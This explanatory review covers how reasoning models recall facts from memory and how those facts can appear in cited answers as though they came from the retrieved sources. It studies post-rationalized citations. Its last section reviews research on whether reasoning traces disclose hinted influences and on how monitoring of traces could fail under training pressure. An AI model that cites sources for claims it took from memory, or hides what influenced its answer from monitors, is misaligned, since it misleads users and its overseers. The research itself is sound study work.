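# Chain-of-thought reasoning and remembered claims in answers based on retrieved sources

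## How a remembered fact can end up in a cited answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training on a large body of text sets the model's numerical weights, which hold a good deal of factual knowledge, called parametric knowledge or parametric memory. A model can answer many questions from this memory alone. A question it must answer without documents or search is called a closed-book question. Because memory contains errors and goes out of date, many products combine the model with a search. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, describe the usual arrangement as two stages. A retriever fetches a small set of passages from the web or another collection, and the model then writes an answer with those passages in its input. The passages are called retrieved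 evidence, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The answers often carry citations, such as a bracketed number after a sentence, that point to a particular passage.

Reasoning models, a newer kind, write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. In the trace, the model may split the question into parts, go through the documents, compare dates and try out an answer. It may also recall facts from training that none of the documents contain. Readers seldom see this happen because chat interfaces often hide the trace by default, as Luo, Rath and colleagues note in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026). Some models let users turn reasoning on or off while keeping the same weights. The question is whether reasoning makes a remembered fact more likely to appear in the final answer as if it came from the documents.

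### How memory and documents share a sentence

Retrieved documents and the model's memory can both influence every token of an answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers, and every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads bring information forward from the text so far. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation, singles out copying heads, which are important for using documents because they carry information from an earlier token to the current position. Feed-forward networks serve mainly as a store of facts from training. *ParamMute* (2025) describes them as a key-value memory, in which a token's incoming representation activates certain keys and the network returns a combination of their values. Each layer adds both contributions to a running sum, from which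 the model predicts the next token.

The division of roles between attention heads and feed-forward networks is only approximate. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), only a small subset of a model's attention heads copy from long contexts. *ParamMute* reports that feed-forward network activity correlates with unfaithful output, meaning output that departs from the documents, but this correlation does not by itself show that stored knowledge caused the departure.

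A reasoning trace adds a complication because it is also text that comes before the answer. Once the model writes a remembered name in the trace, an attention head can copy it from there just as it would copy a name from a document. This is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental finding. It suggests that the trace might matter because it puts information from the model's weights into text, right next to the evidence.

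### The path in three steps

In an invented example, a user asks when the Velmark Bridge opened and who designed it. The search returns one page from a local history site, which gives the opening date, 14 May 1932, but doesn't name the architect. In its reasoning trace, the model takes the date from the page and then adds a name from training, Ines Falk, as the architect. The final answer gives the date in one sentence and Falk's name in another, and cites the same page after each.

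For the sentence about Falk to appear, three things had to happen:

1. The model recalled a fact in the trace.
2. The fact survived into the answer, although the documents do not state it.
3. The answer presented the fact as sourced.

None of these steps guarantees the next. Experiments with Gemini and Qwen models on closed-book questions show that reasoning helps with recall, but the model can also use the trace to compare the name with the page and find no match. It could then avoid citing the page for the name, either by leaving the architect out or by naming Falk and adding that the page does not mention her.

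The trace can differ considerably from the text that reaches the reader. Luo and colleagues gave five current models documents that contradicted facts all five had answered correctly from memory, and asked for an answer with a short justification. Only about a third of responses mentioned the contradiction in the trace and the justification. Gemini and the two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) mentioned it substantially more often in the trace than in the justification, while Claude did the reverse. The experiment tracked warnings about a contradiction, so it doesn't measure how often remembered facts in the trace reach the answer, but the differences between models are a reason not to expect one rate for all of them.

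Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to fit. Some systems do this by design because they write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents. A model that writes its citations along with the answer can do it too, and Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalized.

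Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the test on a smaller model and added a control. The model answered each question from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and had cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that sentence into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set based on other web pages. No citations moved without the pasted words. A few matching words can therefore be enough to move a citation to a different passage. The test doesn't show whether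 Ledger's name came from the model's memory, because the article on Ledger was among the passages both times.

### Support and truth

If Falk did design the bridge, the claim about her is true but unsupported, because it doesn't appear in the retrieved evidence. If someone else designed the bridge, the claim is both false and unsupported. If a remembered date of 1931 appears in the trace and the answer repeats it, the answer contradicts the page. The remembered date may still be correct, since local history pages contain mistakes.

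Factual accuracy compares a claim with the world. Support compares it with the retrieved evidence. The two measures give different verdicts on the bridge:

| Claim in the answer | Situation | Accurate? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932 | On the page, and correct | Yes | Yes |
| Opened in 1932 | On the page, but the page is wrong | No | Yes |
| Falk designed it | Not on the page, but correct | Yes | No |
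| Falk designed it | Not on the page, and wrong | No | No |
| Opened in 1931 | Contradicts a correct page | No | No |
| Opened in 1931 | Contradicts a mistaken page | Yes | No |

Only a test of support detects a claim that is true but missing from the cited source. A test of accuracy marks the claim as correct, so a model that fills gaps in its documents with correct facts from memory will score higher than one that leaves them open. Some evaluators of summaries call such additions benign hallucinations, and the reader does learn a true fact. But a reader who follows the citation will not find that fact there, and cannot tell this answer from one in which the model's memory was wrong.

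A source can support a claim that is false, so a model that follows its evidence perfectly can still repeat an error. Liu and colleagues had annotators go through up to ten Google results for each of a set of unambiguous factual questions. For about a quarter of the questions, the results contained more than one answer.

If the page had named Falk, the model might still have taken the name from memory, and a test of support would have missed this. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. To check for the causal effect, an experimenter has to change something, for instance delete the name from the page and ask again. Support is enough for a reader who only wants to verify the answer, but a study of where the answer came from also has to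 check for the causal effect.

### Why more recall need not mean more leakage

Reasoning can bring up more facts from memory without putting more of them in the answer. The expected number of unsupported claims that reach the answer through the reasoning trace is the number of recalled facts that the documents lack, multiplied by the share of those facts that pass into the answer. Reasoning could raise one factor and lower the other.

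Suppose an answer written with reasoning off contains one unsupported claim from memory. With reasoning on, the trace recalls ten facts that are not in the documents. If 20% of them pass into the answer, it contains two unsupported claims. If only 5% pass, it contains half a claim on average. At 10%, reasoning makes no difference to the number of unsupported claims. An experiment on recall measures only how many facts the trace recalls, so it cannot show whether a model is above or below this break-even point.

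The length of the answer matters too. An answer with two unsupported claims out of forty has a lower rate of them than an answer with one out of ten, but its reader encounters more of them. A study that reports only the rate, or only the count, could give the wrong impression of what changed.

### Earlier tests: when memory and documents disagree

Before reasoning models existed, researchers were already studying how a model's memory influences its answers, mostly through knowledge conflicts. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge conflict as a discrepancy between the knowledge in a model's parameters and the information in its prompt. For example, the retrieved evidence may give one answer and the model's memory another. Conflicts are convenient for experiments because researchers can usually tell from the answer whether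 it matches the evidence or the model's memory.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another entity. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany". The main models in the study were versions of T5, an earlier language model from Google, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from passages. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, returned the memorised answer up to 20% of the time. For a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the figure reached 75%.

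Longpre and colleagues also defined a memorization ratio, which later studies took over:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

p_o is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share in which it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither. It grew with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it rose from below 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

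Swapping a name in a passage can leave other details that reveal the change. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the United States and then mentions the Washington Monument. To avoid this problem, they had ChatGPT write a fluent new passage supporting the wrong answer. They first asked each model to answer the question from memory and give background for its answer, and kept only the cases in which the model gave the same answer again when shown that background as evidence. This was meant to ensure that the memory was firm. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when all the evidence opposed the remembered answer. With one passage on each side, it rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

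The models readily gave up a remembered answer when nothing in the prompt backed it, and much less readily when something did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a study by a single independent researcher, reports similar results. It attributes the gap between the two older results to the coherence of the passages, and tests five newer models with short contradicting statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone statement 99.1% and 98.4% of the time, but only 85.1% and 84.0% of the time when they had already given their own answer in an earlier turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed. A reasoning trace that spells out a remembered answer might have a similar effect, since it also puts the memory into words beside the document. However, a trace is different from an earlier turn, and the experiment did not compare reasoning on with reasoning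 off.

The two older papers predate reasoning models, and their main results concern documents that contradict what a model remembers. The Velmark Bridge case is different because the documents leave out the architect's name rather than contradict it. Following the evidence there means leaving the architect out, and a model that follows every contradicting document might still fill every gap from memory. The closest test in Xie and colleagues used passages unrelated to the question. With one such passage, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. With three, the remembered answer fell to 5.9%. However, ChatGPT was choosing from fixed options that included "uncertain", and a model writing free text isn't shown that option.

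### What a decisive comparison needs

An experiment to settle whether reasoning changes the number of unsupported claims would run the same model weights with reasoning on and with reasoning off. Two separately trained models differ in many other ways, so a gap between them could have many causes. Both runs would also need the same documents. If the model did its own searching, it might find different pages with reasoning on, and those pages could cause the change in unsupported claims. Finally, the experimenter would have to check whether the documents support each claim in the answer, even the claims that are true.

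The instructions must also stay the same. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, they followed it almost every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in view, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. The documents should also have deliberate gaps. The experimenter could first confirm with a closed-book question that the model recalls the architect, then supply a page that lacks the name. With the traces saved, the experimenter could count the recalled facts and the surviving ones separately, and so learn both factors of the product.

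A test of reasoning could use much of the design that Khan and Bhuyan used to study training. They compared one base model with three search agents that other groups had developed from it, and gave all four the same five passages and the same prompt. Sample size and how often models decline to answer would matter in a test of reasoning too. Khan and Bhuyan's samples were large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Their four models declined to answer between 15% and 52% of questions. If reasoning makes a model decline more often, the number of unsupported claims will fall for that reason alone, even if the remaining answers include remembered claims just as often.

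## Gemini and Qwen answering from memory with reasoning on and off

The model has to remember Ines Falk's name before it can include it in an answer about who designed the Velmark Bridge, and turning reasoning on doesn't change whether the weights hold that name. A reasoning trace helps with a mathematical problem because the model can write down intermediate results and build on them, but the question of who designed a bridge has no intermediate results.

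Gekhman, Herzig and four co-authors (2026) report in *Thinking to recall* that reasoning still helps with such questions. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off. The models answered 1,000 closed-book questions from each of two sets. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's set of short, difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions fills templates with names, and the team used four of its 24 templates: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and whom a person married. These answers are harder to guess than a person's profession, which a model can often get right by naming a common one.

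The team drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate for a question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k answers are wrong. A model that answers correctly in 2 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of about 19% and a pass@50 of about 75%.

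Reasoning could raise ordinary accuracy (pass@1) in two ways. It may only increase the probability of right answers that the model already produces occasionally with reasoning off, in which case the scores for the two modes converge as k grows. Or it may produce right answers that almost never appear with reasoning off, in which case a gap remains even at large k. Earlier studies of mathematics and code usually found that the gains faded at large k. In this experiment, the gap persisted for all three models and both sets of questions.

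A model's weights may still store an answer that doesn't appear in 100 samples, so the result only concerns what the model can recall. Users also normally see one answer, not 100. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, scored single answers and also found gains from reasoning. They turned reasoning off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning trace empty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo-3-7B-Think. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than one percentage point.

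### Extra computation

Each token a model writes takes another pass through its layers, and later tokens can use what earlier passes computed. A reasoning trace might therefore help even if its words meant nothing. To test this, the team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length, and had the model answer from there. This substantially improved recall compared with reasoning off.

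In one case, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, even though the trace only restated the question and planned a search that the model could not run. A long run of "Let me think." also led to 2018, but a very short one led to a wrong answer. Across the questions, longer filler brought diminishing returns and never did as well as the real traces.

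Filler does not help every model on every task. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding dots, numbers or letters after the question improves several open-weight models' performance on tasks with a hidden intermediate step, such as picking a letter out of a city name that the model must first recall. The largest Qwen 3 model in that study rose from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve on addition. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models answering without a reasoning trace, found no overall effect of filler across its benchmarks. Gekhman's team put the filler where the reasoning trace normally goes, and acknowledged that Gemini may simply do better in reasoning mode. The evidence that extra computation helps is therefore good for Gemini-2.5-Flash on factual questions, but weaker for reasoning models in general.

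If the account is right, some remembered facts never appear in the trace. For example, the trace could discuss only the bridge's opening date, and Falk's name could first appear in the answer. An experimenter who counted recalled facts in saved traces would miss the name.

### Priming by related facts

Real reasoning traces worked better than filler text, so their content must matter too. On these simple questions, the traces contained few logical steps and many related facts. Gekhman and Herzig propose that writing these facts down makes the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

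To test this, the team had to separate the facts from the rest of the reasoning trace. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted complete, self-contained factual sentences and left out search plans, interpretations of the question and bare keywords. Gemini-2.5-Flash then deleted sentences that only repeated the question. A last filter removed sentences that revealed the answer. It ran twice, once for the correct answer and once for the model's own answer, which could differ. Sentences that mentioned the answer in another context could stay.

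The team gave the remaining list of facts back to Gemini-2.5-Flash, either in place of its reasoning trace or in the prompt with reasoning off. Each version had a control that replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length. The model did much better with the facts than with the filler in both versions, so the length of the text cannot explain the gain. Reasoning mode cannot explain it either, since the facts also helped with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, the model did as well with the short list in place of the trace as it did with the full trace.

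A sentence in the list could still have mentioned the answer in passing. When the team deleted every such sentence, the list helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

The team illustrates priming with the kings of Nepal. Asked for the tenth king with reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The team then removed the tenth king from the list, put the rest in the prompt and turned reasoning off, and the model still named Birendra. With filler of the same length in place of the list, it named the seventh king. The example is favourable because a list of the first nine kings also removes the need to count. Questions about who wrote a book or married a person don't usually depend on a sequence like that.

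The version with the list in the prompt resembles retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt included an instruction to use the context if relevant and otherwise to rely on the model's own knowledge. The context helped the model recall the answer without stating it. A page about the Velmark Bridge might help a model recall Falk's name in the same way, even with reasoning off. That would raise the number of remembered claims with reasoning on and off, and reasoning might then add less than it does on closed-book questions. This is a conjecture, because the facts in the experiment came from the model's own traces, not from a search.

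### False facts in the trace

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be wrong. The team had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact with a web search, and called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct. They excluded traces that had no facts or included facts the checker could not judge. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

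These figures mix easy and hard questions. A hard question can produce both false facts in the trace and a wrong answer, even if the false facts don't cause the wrong answer. Comparing different traces for the same question is fairer. The team took the questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and at least ten clean ones, and left out those that the model always or never got right. For each remaining question, it plotted the share of correct answers after traces with a false fact against the share after clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

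If the first line passes through the origin, a model that gets a question right after 50% of clean traces would get it right after about 42% of traces with a false fact. This gap is much smaller than in the pooled figures, where the success rate after a false fact is 0.64 times the clean rate on SimpleQA Verified and 0.45 times on EntityQuestions. Much of the pooled gap therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the questions.

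Even the fairer comparison does not prove that false facts cause wrong answers. A trace that lists more facts has more chances to include a false one, and it may be longer because the question was hard for the model. Some of the clean rates are also based on as few as ten traces, and random variation in such rates pulls a fitted slope below 1. The labels are uncertain too, because the checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so obscure true facts may have counted as false. The team agreed with all 20 labels it checked by hand, but that is a small sample.

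On SimpleQA Verified, the model still answered correctly after about a quarter of the traces that contained a false fact. Each answer there is a single name, date or place, so the false fact could be left out of it. Such false facts still matter for cited answers, because an answer of several paragraphs could include them even when it answers the question correctly.

The team also estimated what a system would gain by choosing among traces. The table gives the expected share of correct answers:

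| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Using this method in practice would require many traces per question and a web search for every recalled fact, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and Herzig suggest training with a reward based on the same preference instead.

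The preference has a drawback for a system that cites documents, because it rewards true claims whether or not the documents support them. Training on such a reward could reduce false claims while making true but unsupported ones more common.

### Which facts reasoning recovers

A model can fail a factual question because its weights don't hold the fact, or because it doesn't recall a fact they do hold. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with reasoning on and off. They say a model encodes a fact if, with reasoning off, it can read the source text up to a missing name or date and supply it in more than half of its gradable attempts. A model knows a fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions about it, two of them reversed. For the fact that Oasis played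 its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis first played, and a reverse question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% with reasoning off and 11% to 12% with it on. Across the models built for reasoning, turning it on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts it did not encode. Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent when the same question was repeated, so more varied guessing does not explain the improvement.

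Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on facts from the most visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. For example, a model is likely to have stored the name of a little-known bridge's architect but fail to produce it without reasoning.

When a model answered correctly about a fact it did not seem to encode, it may have inferred the answer from other facts or made an educated guess. Calderon and colleagues consider these answers less reliable and warn that depending on them may encourage hallucinations.

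### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Turning reasoning on helps recall, but making it longer often does not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions with varying lengths of reasoning. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy, and it often raised the hallucination rate (here, the share of all questions answered incorrectly). GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

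Much of the change came from how often the models attempted an answer. Most had instructions to answer only when sure. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer, 95.0% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini instead gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because it declined more questions. Counting only correct answers would not reveal either change.

The traces of gpt-oss-20b show how a model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. In one trace, the model first wrote that AAAI, a society for AI research, had honoured someone "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and ended up giving the wrong year with fair confidence. In longer traces, wrong answers also appeared earlier and came up more often. In an answer based on documents, such repetition would put the same unsupported claim in the model's context several times.

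These results do not show that better reasoning makes models less factual overall. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help compared with leaving it off. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specific intervention improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability. If a model declines fewer questions, it can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 also gives more of both on questions about people.

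### Training models to recall more

Reasoning models get much of their training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer. Ma and Hewitt similarly trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions by rewarding correct final answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions without documents. On the harder SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

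The traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the reasoning in them did not look consistently better. Often the trained model simply stated the right answer earlier. The reward also gave a properly formatted wrong answer the same score as a properly formatted refusal, so the model could not raise its score by refusing instead of guessing.

Training of this kind seems to improve access to facts a model already holds. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions about obscure facts that it could not answer. The model then correctly answered 10.1% of a separate set of questions about common facts, all of which it had previously failed in three attempts. After ordinary training on the same obscure facts, without trial and error, it correctly answered 0.96%.

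They also compared two separately trained models on a multiple-choice test of medical codes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. When prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering, R1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 71.7%. V3 evidently already held much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack, and the original gap between the models does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

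### Recall beside incomplete evidence

In all the comparisons so far, the models answered without retrieved evidence. The results show that models write remembered facts, some of them false, into their reasoning traces, but not how many of those facts would appear in an answer based on documents.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and up to ten short statements of the form subject, relation, object. A retriever had picked these statements from a collection built from documents. Before giving them to the models, the researchers removed every statement that contained the correct answer, so a correct answer to a question about a single fact had to come from the model's memory or a lucky guess.

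Given the same statements, Qwen3-8B answered 50.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly with reasoning off and 60.1% with reasoning on. Its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.8% to 33.8%. Nearly all these correct answers are true but unsupported by the definition used for the bridge, and reasoning made them more common on these two datasets. On HotpotQA, where a question combines several facts, reasoning lowered the share of correct answers from 36.2% to 33.5%. The scores do not include false claims from memory, and the experiment did not test whether the model presented its answers as sourced.

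Ying and colleagues wanted to increase this kind of recall. They trained models to write the missing facts as statements alongside the retrieved ones, and a second model answered from both. A language model they used to examine the additions classified over 80% as supplying facts that could not be derived from the retrieved statements.

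## Qwen3 reading retrieved passages: when its reasoning turns to memory

Ying and colleagues removed every statement containing the answer before testing Qwen3-8B. An ordinary search, by contrast, may return everything needed to answer a question, only part of it, or passages about something else. In *LiR3AG*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how Qwen3 reasons about passages from an ordinary retriever.

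The researchers gave Qwen3 500 questions from HotpotQA together with the retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the reasoning traces into two patterns, which the researchers had defined from preliminary observations. In context-grounded reasoning, the model treats the passages as reliable and makes little use of its own knowledge. In knowledge-reconciled reasoning, it compares the passages with its own knowledge and resolves conflicts or fills gaps. GPT-4o-mini put 58.8% of the traces in the first group and 39.0% in the second. The remaining 2.2% were ambiguous.

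In the example of the first pattern, the passages identify two films, *Manson* and *500 Years Later*, as documentaries, and the trace quickly reaches the correct answer. In the example of the second, the passages are irrelevant. The model first writes that the context "doesn't mention" the necessary information, then uses its own knowledge, and the trace becomes long and complicated.

According to Chen and colleagues, the reasoning usually turns to memory because the retrieved passages are irrelevant, which fits the Velmark Bridge case. When given irrelevant passages in Xie and colleagues' test, ChatGPT seldom turned to memory, but it could choose "uncertain" instead. The Qwen3 study did not test the same questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages, so it can't show how much more often Qwen3 turns to memory when a search fails.

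### Accuracy with reasoning on and off

Chen and colleagues also ran three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same retrieval method. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, first with reasoning off, then on. All four datasets have questions that combine several facts.

| Dataset | 8B, with passages | 14B, with passages | 32B, with passages | 32B, no passages |
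|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.0 → 32.8 | 34.2 → 35.6 | 34.6 → 38.0 | 17.6 → 25.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 46.2 → 56.2 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 46.8 → 57.9 | 37.0 → 39.4 |
| MuSiQue | 13.4 → 23.9 | 16.0 → 23.2 | 18.2 → 27.1 | 3.2 → 8.6 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 60.2 → 59.6 | 62.8 → 59.8 | 65.8 → 64.2 | 58.0 → 60.8 |

Reasoning raised scores on three of the four datasets, by up to 11 percentage points. It lowered them slightly on MultiHop-RAG, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overthinking.

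The last column helps show where the benefit comes from. On 2WikiMultihopQA, reasoning added 11.1 points for the 32B model with passages and only 2.4 without them. Most of the 11.1-point gain probably comes from connecting facts across the passages. On HotpotQA, the dataset used in the trace analysis, reasoning added more without passages (7.8 points) than with them (3.4). The 32B model could answer a quarter of the HotpotQA questions without passages, so some of its correct answers with passages may also have come from memory, and exact match scoring doesn't separate those from answers based on the passages.

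The answering model can also get this benefit without reasoning itself. In the researchers' proposed system, GPT-4o-mini filters the passages, puts them in a useful order and arranges them as steps, and Qwen3-8B answers from the steps with reasoning off. This system scored 40.2% on HotpotQA, more than the 32B model with reasoning on. It may still draw on memory, however. With the retriever removed, it answered 17.8% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 3.8% for Qwen3-8B on its own. GPT-4o-mini had probably supplied some of the missing facts from memory.

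### What the 39% counts

The trace analysis labels 39% of Qwen3's traces "knowledge-reconciled", but the label covers too many different behaviours for that figure to be the share of answers containing remembered claims. Suppose that in one trace Qwen3 notes that the page doesn't name the architect, recalls Ines Falk and gives her as the answer. In another, it recalls Falk, finds no confirmation on the page and leaves her out. In a third, it recalls an opening date of 1931, compares it with the page and accepts the page's date of 1932. All three traces could count as knowledge-reconciled, but only the first leads to an unsupported claim in the answer.

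The labels also apply to whole traces, so a trace that recalls one fact counts the same as a trace that recalls ten, and a trace labelled context-grounded may still take one of its links from memory. A finer analysis would compare each statement in the trace with the passages, as studies of search agents have done. The current analysis does not measure what share of the recalled facts appear in the answer. HotpotQA answers are usually a name, a date or a yes or no, so most of what a trace recalls would not appear there.

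The 39% also does not show that reasoning increases the use of memory, because with reasoning off the model can still draw on its weights but produces no trace to label. Even with reasoning on, some remembered facts may never appear in the trace, as the experiments on closed-book questions suggested.

A single model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels, and models vary in how well they judge reasoning traces. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess analyses of security flaws in code, given the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The models' chance-corrected agreement with human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect, while two human experts reached 0.56 with each other. That task was hard, whereas in *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) a model only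 had to identify which answer a piece of text favoured, and it matched human annotators about 95% of the time. Telling a recalled fact from a retrieved one is probably easier than judging an analysis of a security flaw, but GPT-4o-mini would still have had to compare each trace carefully with several passages. The sampling error on the 39% is only about four points with 500 traces, so wrong labels are the greater worry.

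Whether turning to memory is a fault depends on what the user needs. If the user only wants to know who designed the bridge, Falk's name is more useful than no answer, provided the memory is right. But a user writing a heritage report needs a source for every statement, and is worse off if the answer cites the page for a name that came from memory.

### Do traces say what influenced an answer?

Phrases such as "the context doesn't mention" make a trace look like a record of where each fact came from. Most tests of whether traces disclose their influences use planted cues. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a line to multiple-choice exam questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, and a second model judged whether the reasoning attributed the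 switch to the professor's opinion rather than just repeating the line.

DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model. The two models were trained separately and both wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the difference doesn't show the effect of turning reasoning on. Chua and Evans suspect that it comes from training. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, while conventional models are trained with reward models that score the whole response and may penalize an admission of outside influence. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the cue, though they call this indirect evidence.

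R1 acknowledged other cues less often. It acknowledged a long argument for one option 34% of the time and a black square marking an option 25% of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models' acknowledgment rates were near zero.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Young then tried the same hint types on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

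R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. His hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model's provider may have updated it in the meantime. The judging method can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, a newer relative of the models in the retrieval study, one method gave 68.3% and another 98.9%. Such figures are more useful for comparing cues within a study than for measuring how honest a model's traces are in general.

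*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints in the form of puzzles, such as a multiplication problem or a set of constraints to satisfy. The models tended to write out how they solved the puzzle even when they could have solved it without doing so. The paper warns that this tendency could disappear if training penalised models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning traces.

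All of these experiments concern text that researchers added to the prompt. A model can easily name such a cue, like the professor or the puzzle, because the text is there to refer to, but a remembered fact has no such text. Even a model that reliably mentions the professor might write "the architect was Ines Falk" in its reasoning without indicating where the name came from.

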